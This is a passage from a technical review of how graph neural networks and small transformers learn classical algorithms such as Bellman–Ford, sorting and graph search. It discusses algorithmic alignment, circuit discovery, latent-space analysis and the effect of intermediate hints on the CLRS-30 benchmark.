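`δ_(n·m)(s) = δ_n(m•s) + δ_m(s)`

Here n·m means that messages n and m arrive together, and + stands for whatever operation combines the things a node sends. So processing the messages together must have the same effect on the neighbours as processing them one after the other. Mathematicians call a function with this property a 1-cocycle, hence the paper's title.

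Bellman–Ford satisfies the condition. Suppose node a receives the candidates 4 from s and 3 from b. If they arrive together, a sends 3 to its neighbours. If the 4 arrives first, a sends 4 and later 3, and the neighbours keep whichever gives the shorter path. If the 3 arrives first, a need not send anything when the 4 arrives. If nodes added the numbers they received instead of taking the minimum, a node that starts at 0 would send 7 if both numbers arrived together, but 4 and then 7 if they arrived separately, and its neighbour would end up with 11 instead of 7.

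Bellman–Ford can therefore process its updates in different orders and still reach the same final distances, which complicates any test of intermediate values. If a trained network does not reproduce the rows 3, 1, 5 and 3, 1, 4 for a, b and t after the second and third layers, it is not running the simultaneous version, but it might still be running Bellman–Ford on a different schedule.

The paper compares three kinds of GNN on CLRS-30. All three update their nodes simultaneously, but they differ in how much a change of timing would affect them. The first sums its messages and uses a learned update. The second uses a maximum for both aggregation and update, so a node keeps its old values unless a message exceeds them, which makes the identity much easier to represent. The third also uses a message function that roughly satisfies a corresponding condition, so that sending a message before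 all its inputs are final does no harm.

Overall performance on larger test inputs improved from the first design to the third. On breadth-first search, Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall, where useful updates can occur all over the graph, both designs that use a maximum did much better than the one that uses a sum. On depth-first search, which follows one route as far as possible before backing up, and on other sequential algorithms, the third design often gave better or more consistent results than the second. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of tolerating changes in timing, because the first two designs differ in their aggregation as well as their update, and a maximum suits many of these algorithms anyway.

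### Parallel algorithms need fewer layers

Another response to the mismatch is to change the algorithm instead of the network. Engelmayer and colleagues treat each node as a processor and each layer as a unit of time. Running a sequential algorithm on n nodes wastes most of them, since only one does useful work in each layer. They measure this by node efficiency, the number of operations in the sequential algorithm divided by the product of the number of nodes and the number of layers.

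To sort 64 items, for example, bubble sort compares neighbouring items one pair at a time and makes up to 63 + 62 + … + 1 = 2,016 comparisons. Odd–even transposition sort also makes up to 2,016 comparisons between neighbours, but it handles 32 separate pairs at once in odd rounds and 31 in even rounds, so it finishes within 64 rounds. With one comparison per layer, bubble sort needs 2,016 layers and has a node efficiency of 1/64, or about 2%. With one round per layer, odd–even transposition sort needs 64 layers and has an efficiency of about 49%.

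Engelmayer and colleagues trained the same networks on hints from sequential and parallel algorithms for three tasks. Training inputs had at most 16 items, and test inputs had 64. The table shows test scores in percent for a standard message-passing GNN, averaged over three seeds. A strongly connected component of a directed graph is a largest possible group of nodes that can all reach one another.

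| Task | Sequential algorithm | Score | Parallel algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a sorted list | binary search | 79.8 | compare all items at once | 100.0 |
| Sorting | bubble sort | 34.5 | odd–even transposition sort | 52.4 |
| Strongly connected components | Kosaraju's algorithm | 34.0 | search forwards and backwards from a node | 75.0 |

Training was also faster. For sorting, it took less than a quarter of the time with the parallel algorithm.

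Efficiency predicts accuracy only loosely, as Engelmayer and colleagues acknowledge. For strongly connected components, the parallel algorithm and Kosaraju's have the same worst-case efficiency, but the parallel one scored more than twice as high. A likely reason is that it uses breadth-first search, which GNNs learn well, whereas Kosaraju's uses depth-first search. For sorting, the parallel and sequential algorithms differ greatly in theoretical efficiency, but the parallel score had a standard deviation of 23 points across seeds, more than the gap between the two averages.

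These results show that the number of layers depends on the choice of algorithm, even when the network and the task stay the same. They do not show which algorithm a network would learn without hints, because the hints specified one in each case. Even with hints, a network may not follow the specified algorithm, since some networks sorted a list in fewer steps than the algorithm they were trained to imitate.

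The amount of work in one step of an algorithm also varies. In breadth-first search, a single layer lets a node examine all its neighbours, which a sequential program would do one at a time. Conversely, approximating one program instruction may require a whole subnetwork. The number of steps in a textbook version of an algorithm is therefore a poor estimate of network depth unless each step fits into one layer.

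### A list of candidates

Alignment can still narrow down the possibilities, because one can list the algorithms that a given network could run with simple modules and count the layers each requires. In the monster trainer game, the graph has 11 nodes, including the trainer, and the longest of the shortest paths has seven edges.

| Candidate | Kept at each node | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford from the trainer | one distance | 7 |
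| Search from both ends | two distances | 4 |
| Repeated doubling | distances to all 11 nodes | 4 |
| Collecting the whole input | data on all objects | 1 |

Repeated doubling builds longer paths by joining two paths from the previous round. The first layer could collect the direct costs between objects, and the next three could extend the paths to two, four and eight edges. The modules of Xu and colleagues had at least 128 units in each hidden layer, enough to hold 11 distances. A network could instead collect the whole input in a single layer, but the readout would then have to solve the entire problem.

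The four-layer network's accuracy rules out plain Bellman–Ford with one round per layer. Shallower networks' weak results suggest that training doesn't find a readout that can solve the whole problem. Search from both ends and repeated doubling remain possible, so even if four layers are the minimum, that does not identify one algorithm.

The value of M can help rank the algorithms. Theorem 3.5 requires greater accuracy for each output when a module has more outputs. If we count only the additions in the messages, with δ = 0.05 and separate modules for each layer plus a readout, the bound is about three times Bellman–Ford's for search from both ends and more than a hundred times Bellman–Ford's for doubling. Search from both ends is therefore the better match of the two algorithms that fit in four layers. With seven layers, the network could also run plain Bellman–Ford, which has the smallest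 bound of the three. These are upper bounds on the number of examples, and they do not determine which solution gradient descent will find.

The number of layers that alignment predicts is also provisional. It is the smallest number needed by any known candidate algorithm with simple modules, so a new candidate can lower it, as search from both ends did from seven to four. A firm minimum can be derived only from how far information must travel and how much of it each vector can hold. Choosing among the remaining candidates requires either extra conditions on training or measurements inside the trained network.

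## What trained shortest-path networks compute inside

Test scores are often consistent with several algorithms, so some researchers have examined the trained networks themselves. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) studied the vectors that a GNN trained on shortest paths produces and the mistakes it makes. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) removed connections from such GNNs to see which connections their answers depend on.

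### How to find a circuit

He and colleagues look for a circuit, a small subset of a network's connections that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour. A connection here is a single weight between two units. All nodes of the input graph share the same modules, so the circuit includes each of its weights only once, however many nodes the graph has.

The direct way to test a connection is to remove it and measure how the output changes. For their first network, this would take 18,240 runs per input, one for each connection. He and colleagues instead use attribution patching, a method from research on language models that estimates the effects of all the removals together:

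1. Run the network on a normal graph and record the value of every unit.
2. Run it on a corrupted copy that has the same nodes and edges but misleading numbers. For shortest paths, every edge weight becomes 0. The source's starting value changes from 0 to 1,000, which stands for infinity, and every other node's changes from 1,000 to 0.
3. For each connection, multiply the change in the sending unit's value by the rate at which the difference between the two outputs responds to the receiving unit.

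If the sending unit's value falls from 3 to 0 and the rate is 0.2, the score is 0.6, ignoring the sign. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. A more careful version averages the rate over 20 inputs between the corrupted graph and the normal one, since the rate at a single input can be misleading.

Each connection gets one score per node, and He and colleagues average these scores over all nodes and graphs before taking the absolute value. A connection whose effects have opposite signs at different nodes can therefore score low even if it matters.

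To build the circuit, the method takes the highest-scoring connection, finds the input-to-output path through it with the highest total score, and adds that whole path. It then repeats this for the highest-scoring connection not yet included. Adding whole paths ensures that the circuit can always run as a network of its own, whereas simply keeping the highest-scoring connections could leave gaps, such as a unit that receives values but passes none on.

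### Ten connections out of 18,240

The first network copies a design by Nerem and colleagues. It has two layers, takes the minimum of the messages, and learns to output the distances after two rounds of Bellman–Ford. Every node has an edge to itself. The training graphs have at most six nodes, while the 300 test graphs have up to 200. During training, a penalty on weight size pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

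The circuit that He and colleagues found has ten connections, five per layer. In each layer, two connections bring the neighbour's distance and the edge weight into the same hidden unit, which adds them. A third carries the sum out as the message. The aggregation takes the minimum, and the last two connections pass that minimum through the update module. On the four-node example graph, such a network would output 3 for a, 1 for b and 5 for t, which are the distances after round 2.

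A theorem by Nerem and colleagues predicts the same number, mL + mK + K, where m is the number of weight matrices in each module, L is the number of network layers and K is the number of rounds. All three are 2, which gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

He and colleagues measure the error on the test graphs with

`error = average over graphs of the sum over nodes v of | 1 − y_v / f_v |`

where y_v is the correct distance, f_v is the network's output, and the sum covers the nodes within two edges of the source. The full network's error is 0.0578, and the circuit's on its own is 0.0545, so the other 18,230 connections contribute nothing useful. Since the formula adds up the nodes' relative errors, an error of 0.0578 on a graph with 100 such nodes is only about 0.06% per node.

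Removing the circuit raises the error to about 21,871, which shows that the network needs those connections. The size of the error is not very informative, because the formula divides by the output and the outputs have probably dropped close to zero. For example, if the correct distance is 5 and the output is 0.01, that node alone adds 499.

The result mainly validates the method, since the theorem had already predicted the solution, but it also shows that ordinary training reaches that solution in practice. The corrupted inputs were unnecessary here because the penalty had made most weights so small that ranking connections by weight alone found an equally good circuit. Four more training runs from different initial weights produced circuits that do the same thing with different units, so comparing individual units across runs would not have revealed the similarity.

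He and colleagues did not use the test of causal structure described earlier, which copies values from one run into another. However, the circuit has only ten connections, which leaves little room for another algorithm. Each node passes a single number from the first layer to the second, and the final distances can be correct only if that number is the distance after round 1, up to a scale factor. So layers correspond to rounds in this network. The design makes this likely, because the network has as many layers as rounds and uses the right aggregation. There is also no marked destination from which a backward search could start.

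### The circuit shrinks after the network has learned the task

The full network performs well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, but the ten final connections perform well alone only from about epoch 3,000. Before then, He and colleagues found larger circuits, with 73 connections at epoch 1,000 (error 0.0578) and 31 at epoch 2,000 (error 0.0565).

The early circuit needed the extra connections. In other studies, later training removed leftover circuits that memorised training examples or followed unreliable rules. Here, several units seem to have shared work that a single unit later did alone. A good test score at epoch 1,000 therefore does not mean that the ten-connection circuit has formed. He and colleagues report the size and error of the larger circuits but do not work out their arithmetic, so it is uncertain whether those circuits also perform one round per layer.

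In another experiment, they left out the edges from each node to itself. The aggregation then returns only the best candidate x from the neighbours, and the update module has to compare it with the node's old distance y. The trained network does this with a ReLU:

`min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)`

In round 2 on the example graph, the source's best candidate distance is 1 + 1 = 2, through b, and its old distance is 0, so the formula gives 2 − 2 = 0. The learned weights inside the first layer's ReLU are 0.5905 for x and 0.6102 for y, so the layer corrects x only when x is more than about 3% larger than y. When the difference is smaller than that, the layer keeps x even though y is slightly smaller.

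This circuit has 17 connections and reached its smallest form only at about epoch 18,000. Theorem 3.5 gives no bound for learning a minimum, but in this case gradient descent found a nearly exact way to compute it.

### Reachability from a distance threshold

He and colleagues trained a second network to find both the distances and which nodes are reachable from the source within two edges. Each node has a second input for breadth-first search, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. The network scored 1.00 on reachability in the test.

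Its circuit, with 11 of 18,432 connections, is almost the same as the one for distances alone. The reachability output comes from a unit that holds the distance:

`output = −0.2927 × value + 2.6463`

A positive output means "reachable". The network does not run a separate breadth-first search. It compares its own distance value with a fixed threshold.

The circuit alone predicts reachability correctly for 98.31% of nodes. Without the circuit, the network classifies every node as reachable and is correct for 81.98%. The full network is correct for every node, so the remaining connections still affect the answer for almost 2% of nodes, and the threshold explains most but not all of the behaviour.

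The threshold follows from He and colleagues' formula, though they do not calculate it. The output is zero when the value is 2.6463 / 0.2927 ≈ 9.04, in the unit's scale. Most training graphs are short paths with two adjustable edge weights, one at most 4 and the other at most 5, so distances on them do not exceed 9. If the unit's scale is the same as that of the distances, the threshold lies just above this range.

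The formula also suggests inputs that could expose the shortcut. One test is to multiply all the edge weights by 10, which doesn't affect reachability. The table applies the formula to the example graph, again assuming that the unit's value equals the distance.

| Node | Distance after two rounds | Output | Distance with weights × 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| b | 1 | 2.35 | 10 | −0.28 |
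| a | 3 | 1.77 | 30 | −6.13 |
| t | 5 | 1.18 | 50 | −11.99 |

With the larger weights, the formula wrongly classifies b, a and t as unreachable. If the unit's scale is smaller than that of the distances, the weights must grow by a larger factor. Another test moves the reachability mark to a different node and leaves the distance inputs unchanged. The answers would follow the mark in breadth-first search, but should stay the same in the 11-connection circuit. These tests are inferred from the formula, and He and colleagues report no results for them.

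The test set included much larger graphs than the training set, as well as trees with many unreachable nodes, but these changes in size and shape did not reveal the shortcut. The perfect score suggests that the test set contained few, if any, reachable nodes with distances above the threshold.

Deriving reachability from distance is valid in principle, because after two rounds of Bellman–Ford a node is reachable within two edges exactly when its distance is finite. But the network treats a fairly small number as infinite. Training on some long but finite distances might raise that threshold. Ye and colleagues found a similar need for difficult examples when studying connectivity. Their one-layer transformer, which can handle graphs of diameter up to 3, failed to generalise when no training graph had a diameter above 2.

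Alignment allows either method, but the weight penalty probably favoured the threshold, which needs one extra connection, while a separate search would need several in each layer.

### One network for seven tasks

The third network is closer to the ones researchers usually train on CLRS-30. It learns seven graph algorithms, each with its own encoder and decoder. All seven share a processor of two GNN layers that runs repeatedly. The processor adds edge information to each neighbour's vector, applies a ReLU and takes the maximum. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent on graphs of 16 nodes, the largest size used in training, and on graphs of 80 nodes.

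| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90 | 98.25 |
| Bellman–Ford | 93.75 | 82.55 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.37 | 81.50 |
| Prim's algorithm | 81.15 | 48.18 |
| Depth-first search | 70.73 | 36.42 |
| Articulation points | 94.63 | 97.42 |
| Bridges | 78.68 | 88.22 |

Articulation points and bridges are nodes and edges whose removal would split the graph.

He and colleagues evaluate a circuit in this network by measuring what share of the predictions change when they remove the circuit and what share stay the same when they keep only the circuit. They combine the two shares with a harmonic mean, so 90% and 60% would give 72%. They call circuits that score well faithful, meaning faithful to the full network rather than to the reference algorithm. A circuit can therefore score well on depth-first search by reproducing the network's many mistakes.

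They also measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, by dividing the total weight of the shared connections by the total weight of the connections in either circuit. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the processor's 99,712 connections. The circuits for Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, which all use edge weights, overlapped strongly. So did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The standard methods for finding articulation points and bridges are based on depth-first search.

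This may explain why training on related tasks together can improve performance on each. It doesn't show that the network runs the same algorithm for related tasks, because the shared connections might only read the edge weights. Unlike the earlier circuits, these are too large to read as a formula. They also leave out the encoders and decoders. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares trained networks with ones whose weights were set directly to run an algorithm, and notes that a surprising amount of computation happens in the decoders.

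### The geometry of a network's vectors

Mirjanić and colleagues trained a network on Bellman–Ford from CLRS-30, with hints. They used a processor without ReLUs, so its only nonlinear operation was the maximum in the aggregation. This is enough to run the algorithm exactly, with the sign changes described earlier.

Each node has a vector of 128 numbers. Mirjanić and colleagues took the maximum of each entry over the nodes to get one vector per graph at each step. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most. When they treated every step of every graph as a separate point, three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variance. That share would be 2.3% if the variance were spread evenly over all 128 directions.

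The vectors therefore have a simple overall structure, but this is only weak evidence for Bellman–Ford. Most of the variance comes from movement between steps, which any process that moves steadily towards a final state could produce. When Mirjanić and colleagues treated each graph's whole sequence of vectors as one point, the share fell to 63.5%. Taking the maximum over the nodes also discards most of the individual distances that the algorithm is supposed to compute.

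A more specific test changes the input in a way that should not affect the algorithm's choices. Give each node u a number h(u) and change the weight of every edge from u to v to

`w_uv + h(u) − h(v)`

Along any path from the source to v, the h values of the nodes in between cancel, so every candidate distance for v changes by the same amount, h(s) − h(v). If h is 1 for node a in the example graph and 0 for the others, edges into a become shorter by 1 and edges out of a become longer by 1. The distance to a falls from 3 to 2, the distance to t stays at 4, and every node keeps the same predecessor.

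In the trained network, graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters. The network's vectors therefore reflect both which comparisons succeed and how large the weights are. Within each cluster, the vectors varied mainly in one direction.

Mirjanić and colleagues then changed the vectors while the network was running. Accuracy was 93.6% without changes, 93.2% with random noise, and 88.6% with noise along the main direction of the nearest cluster, although the results varied by several points. Removing that direction reduced accuracy to 63.5%, so the network evidently uses information stored there, but the test does not identify that information. Removing a single direction averaged over all the clusters reduced accuracy to 5.2%, so the effect is not specific to one group of equivalent graphs.

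Mirjanić and colleagues also varied the number of steps the network ran. Stopping early reduced accuracy sharply, which they take as a sign that the network reaches each node at the same step as Bellman–Ford. But stopping early would also hurt any other algorithm that needs as many steps. Running the network for too long reduced accuracy too, though by less, whereas extra rounds of Bellman–Ford don't change its result.

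### Comparing the network with faulty algorithms

Even when a network's algorithm is unknown, its mistakes can help rule out candidates. Mirjanić and colleagues compared the network's final predictions with those of true Bellman–Ford and three faulty versions:

- Greedy-Ford compares only edge weights instead of whole distances.
- Decay-Ford multiplies the distances by a constant.
- Noisy-Ford adds a small random error to them.

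Selecting by edge weight alone would make t the predecessor of node a in the example graph once t has a distance, because the edge between them has weight 1.

The network's predictions were closest to those of true Bellman–Ford. They were also close to those of Decay-Ford and Noisy-Ford, but not Greedy-Ford. This is good evidence that the network adds up distances along paths. The comparison cannot rule out Dijkstra's algorithm, because it tests only final answers. Also, all the faulty versions in the comparison derive from Bellman–Ford.

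The difference is clearer in the intermediate predictions. Nearly all the nodes the network got wrong at the end had been right at some earlier step, and only about 1% of all nodes were never right. Mirjanić and colleagues point out that true Bellman–Ford never changes a correct answer. This holds for distances, since no later round can change one that is already the shortest. A predecessor can be correct while the route through it is still too long, and another can then replace it for a few rounds. The algorithm always restores the correct predecessor by the end, but the network did not.

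The errors typically arose when two paths had similar lengths. In one ten-node example, a larger network had found the right predecessor for every node reached by step 4, but at step 5 it changed three of these predecessors to wrong ones. The predicted distances of the competing paths were 1.69 and 1.60 for one node, 1.41 and 1.45 for another, and 1.79 and 1.71 for the third.

Mirjanić and colleagues blame the maximum, because training adjusts only the path each comparison selects, even when another is almost equal. They replaced it with a softmax, a weighted average that favours the largest values, and accuracy on graphs with fewer edges than usual rose from 87% to 96.5%. But those graphs also have longer distances, which the original network handled badly. Every node to which it assigned a distance above 1.5 had the wrong predecessor. Scaling the weights down restored its accuracy, so the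 network had not learned a rule that works at every scale. The improvement with softmax therefore doesn't isolate the effect of near-ties. Across CLRS-30, softmax helped the larger network on 15 of the 30 algorithms.

Intermediate predictions are harder to interpret when the network was not trained to produce them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, studied a GNN trained to imitate insertion sort. They applied the decoder for the final answer to the vectors at earlier steps. By step 4, it gave a correctly sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, although insertion sort never finished before step 14. This is evidence against the network using insertion sort, but, as they note, it does not show which other procedure the network uses.

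### A different algorithm for the same problem

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to list the nodes on a shortest path in unweighted graphs of up to ten nodes. Two-layer models learned the task, but one-layer models did not. The researchers found no evidence of dynamic programming in the trained networks.

After the first layer, the network's vectors for edges resemble coordinates taken from the eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian. The line graph has a node for every edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Edges that are close together in the original graph tend to get similar coordinates. In the second layer, some attention heads concentrate on edges at the current node and others on edges at the destination. The network appears to choose the next node by finding an edge near the current node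 whose coordinates are close to those of edges at the destination.

Cohen and colleagues wrote a separate program that follows this method. It found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the transformer. The coordinates and attention patterns also support the explanation that the transformer uses this method. Similar accuracy alone does not prove it, since the program and the transformer could fail on different graphs. The method is approximate, and ten-node graphs may be too small to expose its errors. Like the GNN of Mirjanić and colleagues, the transformer had the most trouble when other paths were almost as short as the best one.

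GNNs and other networks with similar accuracy can also differ internally on tasks without a reference algorithm. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) combines the attention weights from all layers into a map of how information moves between nodes. On graphs where neighbouring nodes tend to belong to different classes, GNNs and graph transformers with similar accuracy had clearly different maps. These maps show where information can come from, but not whether that information affects the answer.

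## Networks that reach the answer without following the taught steps

Researchers can use hints to tie a network's layers directly to an algorithm's rounds. In the 2019 experiments of Veličković and colleagues, each run of the processor is one layer, and its training target is the algorithm's state one round later. A network that hit every target would match Bellman–Ford round by round, at least in the values the decoder reads from its vectors.

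The training graphs had 20 nodes. The table shows the percentage of predecessors that a GNN with maximum aggregation predicted correctly, averaged over all rounds and after the last round alone.

| Training targets | 20 nodes, all rounds | 20 nodes, last round | 100 nodes, all rounds | 100 nodes, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints for Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search | 97.1 | 96.8 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
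| Hints for Bellman–Ford only | 82.4 | 78.3 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Predecessors only, no hints | 79.0 | 95.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

Without hints, the network got 95.6% of the final predecessors right on 20-node graphs, but its earlier predictions often differed from Bellman–Ford's, so its average over all rounds was 79.0%. Hints for both Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search closed this gap and improved the final answers on larger graphs. Bellman–Ford hints alone raised final accuracy by about two percentage points on 100-node graphs but lowered it by 17 on 20-node graphs. Most of the benefit of the combined hints came from learning breadth-first search at the same time.

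### Early doubts about hints

Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* that hints lowered most scores on CLRS-30. They compared three networks with and without hints on the benchmark's larger test inputs. Removing hints raised the mean score of a fully connected message-passing network from 51.0% to 60.0% and improved its scores on 22 of the 30 algorithms. The mean score also rose from 52.3% to 57.0% for PGN and from 44.7% to 49.5% for a network that uses attention.

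Part of this loss may come from how the benchmark used the hints. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* that the network received the correct hints half the time during training but had only its own predictions in testing. PGN also uses hints to decide which nodes exchange messages, so removing the hints changes its graph as well as its training targets.

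The pattern mostly held in a newer network without the mismatch. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) reported lower scores on 12 of 17 algorithms when they used hints as training targets. They write that hints make networks follow the algorithm's steps more closely but have less effect on the final answer. They think the likely reason is that these networks receive the original input again at every step, which helps the final answer more than hints do.

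Bevilacqua and colleagues used hints to construct pairs of inputs that lead to the same next step, and trained the network to produce similar vectors for both at that step. Bubble sort, for example, starts by swapping 2 and 1 whether the list is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 1, 5, 3. Their method beat the network without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms. On heapsort, the score was 32% with hints as targets, 69% without hints and 95% with the new method. The method also adds hints that reverse each pointer, but those alone raised the heapsort score only to 49%.

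Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained networks on insertion sort and decoded their predictions after every step on lists of 64 items to see when the predictions stopped changing. Without hints, almost all the predictions reached their final values in the first few steps. With hints, the predictions changed in a more sequential order, but those from the hint decoder often differed from the network's final output. The network may have treated the hints as a separate task. The experiment compared each prediction with the network's own final answer, so it doesn't show when the predictions became correct.

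Another experiment varied the number of steps in an improved network without hints. Bubble sort's step count grows with the square of the list's length, while insertion sort's, as recorded in CLRS-30, grows linearly. The network scored about 91% with either step count.

Intermediate targets can even encourage guessing if the network lacks the information to meet them. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a transformer to give its final answer after every step when deciding whether one node can reach another. Information could travel only one edge per step, yet after one step the network was right about 65–70% of the time on paths of 12 edges, so it must have relied on local clues. It failed on paths longer than those in training, even with many more steps. A Bellman–Ford hint avoids this problem because one layer receives everything it needs to compute the next round. But in the CLRS-30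 sorting tasks, every item connects to every other, so the information for the final answer is also available after one step.

### An insertion sort that finishes early

Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and keeps the items it has passed in order. Given 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, it leaves the first three numbers alone, moves the 3 between the 2 and the 4, and leaves the 7 where it is. The CLRS-30 hints include the current order, stored as a pointer from each item to the one before it, and the positions the algorithm is working on. The benchmark records one state per inserted item, so a list of 16 numbers takes 15 steps.

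In a September 2026 study, Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS-30 baseline on this task and tested it on 64 lists of 16 numbers. The output decoder produced 5 sorted lists from the vectors at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. It finishes at step 14 when the last number is the largest, which would happen by chance in about 4 of 64 lists.

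After four steps, insertion sort has looked at only the first five numbers. A decoder that correctly places all 16 at that point must be using information about the other 11. During training, the network's error on the final output fell quickly, but its error on the hints hardly changed, and accuracy on a representative hint stayed low at all 15 steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this behaviour "rush-to-output" and regard it as a form of shortcut learning.

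They add that an early sorted list does not show that the network has stopped computing or which sorting procedure it uses, and that the decoder was not meant for vectors from intermediate steps. The decoder also compares pairs of nodes, so it may do some of the sorting itself. The baseline trained for only 1,000 optimisation steps, while most of the CLRS-30 experiments described here used 10,000, so longer training might have improved the hint predictions.

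### A shorter algorithm for sorting

A network that finishes early may be well aligned with a different algorithm. Since every item connects to every other, one layer can compare each item with all the rest. The table shows two ways to do this for the list above.

| Item | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of smaller items | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Largest smaller item | none | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

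Counting the items smaller than a given item gives its place in the sorted list, and this requires a sum in which each smaller item contributes 1 and each larger one contributes 0. The answer CLRS-30 grades is the item just before the given one in sorted order, and finding it requires only a maximum over the smaller items.

Alignment concerns only the map from inputs to answers, so insertion sort has no special status, even if the hints come from it. A one-layer comparison of all pairs needs one message module, while insertion sort needs 15 layers and modules that also track the algorithm's position in the list. We would therefore expect from alignment that a network would use the shorter method, much as the four-layer network in the monster trainer game may have found a shorter search. If a sorting network does so, the failure lies in the attempt to impose insertion sort through hints.

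The results only partly fit this explanation. A network that compared all pairs perfectly would sort every list almost immediately, but 12 of the 64 lists were still wrong at step 10. One reason could be that a list counts as sorted only if all 16 pointers are right. If errors on different pointers were independent, the figures would mean that about 85% of pointers were right at step 2, 91% at step 3, 96% at step 4 and 99% at step 10. Most of the sorting would then happen in the first two steps, and later steps would mainly correct mistakes, which agrees with what Rodionov and Prokhorenkova saw in their network without hints.

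Close values are a likely source of those mistakes. The output of an exact comparison jumps when one number becomes larger than the other, and an MLP with ReLUs can only approximate that jump. For numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is 0.059 for 16 numbers and 0.015 for 64, so a slightly inexact comparison would do worse on longer lists. Comparable networks trained on at most 16 items score only about 70–75% on 64, which is consistent with this explanation, although other approximate methods could fail in the same way.

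A more direct test of the explanation would be to change the last number of a list and decode the vectors again after one or two steps. If the network compares all pairs, the pointer of an earlier item should change when the new number belongs just before that item in sorted order. Under insertion sort, that pointer would not change until the last step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos do not report such a test.

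### Comparing trained weights with hand-set ones

Another way to test whether a trained network follows an algorithm is to build a network that certainly does. Saldyt and Kambhampati translate algorithms directly into the weights of a graph attention network, a GNN in which each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. They call this neural compilation. Their smallest Bellman–Ford network has about 500 parameters and keeps four numbers per node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own index. On the four-node example graph, if s, a, b and t have the indices 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, node a holds (3, 1, 0.5, 0.25) after round 2.

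They then trained networks of the same type, with at least 128 runs in the main comparison. The table gives the mean score on larger graphs in percent, with the best run's score in brackets.

| Algorithm | Trained with hints | Trained without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 (99.7) | 98.7 (100.0) |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6 (92.2) | 90.1 (91.8) |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 (21.0) | 16.5 (20.6) |

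Scores were about 99% for all three algorithms on graphs of the sizes used in training. Leaving out the hints did not lower the scores, but the columns are not strictly comparable because some runs with hints used slightly different settings.

Even the networks trained with hints predicted those hints well only in the first few steps. The attention weights, which show which neighbour a node selects, resembled those of the hand-set network at the start and then diverged. This also happened for breadth-first search, even though the networks' answers were nearly perfect. Across runs, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between how well a network performed and how closely it followed the algorithm.

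The attention network's structure may explain the differences on Bellman–Ford. In the usual design, edge weights affect how much attention each neighbour gets, but they are not part of the vectors being averaged. In round 2, node a can therefore give more attention to b than to s, but it receives b's distance of 1 without the edge's weight of 2 added. The decoder receives both the node vectors and the edge weights, so the network may leave the addition to the decoder. The attention itself might also carry some information about edge weights. If the decoder does the adding, the layers cannot correspond to Bellman–Ford rounds, because that sum is the main operation in each round.

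To test this, Saldyt and Kambhampati let edge weights enter the node vectors directly. The mean score rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, and the standard deviation fell from 6.0 to 1.4 points. The best run hardly improved, so the standard network evidently has some other way to use the weights. In tiny networks with four numbers per node, which have little capacity for a workaround, the same change raised the mean from 39.0% to 74.4%. But the experiment measures only final accuracy, so it does not show where the trained network does the addition.

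The best of 1,024 tiny networks with the change reached only 88.8%, although the hand-set weights show that a perfect solution exists at that size. Gradient descent does not reliably keep such a solution either. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training from hand-set weights, the average score fell to 81–82%, with large differences between runs.

### Why depth-first search is hard to learn

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent works best for algorithms that solve problems in the class NC. A polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve these problems in a number of steps bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search is in NC, but researchers suspect that depth-first search is not. Engelmayer and colleagues got better results with hints from parallel algorithms, which is consistent with this proposal.

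Saldyt and Kambhampati ran two experiments to rule out simpler explanations for the gap between breadth-first and depth-first search. Depth-first search has longer sequences of hints, so they wrote a version of breadth-first search that examines one neighbour at a time. The score was still 92.9%. They also reduced the hints for depth-first search to the predecessors and the visited nodes, which left its score at 11.7%. The length and complexity of the hints therefore do not explain the gap. However, lengthening the hints does not make the answer to breadth-first search more sequential, and a network that largely ignores its hints can still compute it in parallel.

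Saldyt and Kambhampati discuss two other possible causes. First, hand-set weights store each quantity in a single number, while trained networks usually spread information over many, so training may rarely find the exact solution. Second, many inexact algorithms may fit the training data, which would make gradient descent more likely to find one of them. They think the first cause cannot fully explain why breadth-first search is so much easier, although it may affect depth-first search more because the network has to maintain a stack of nodes to return to.

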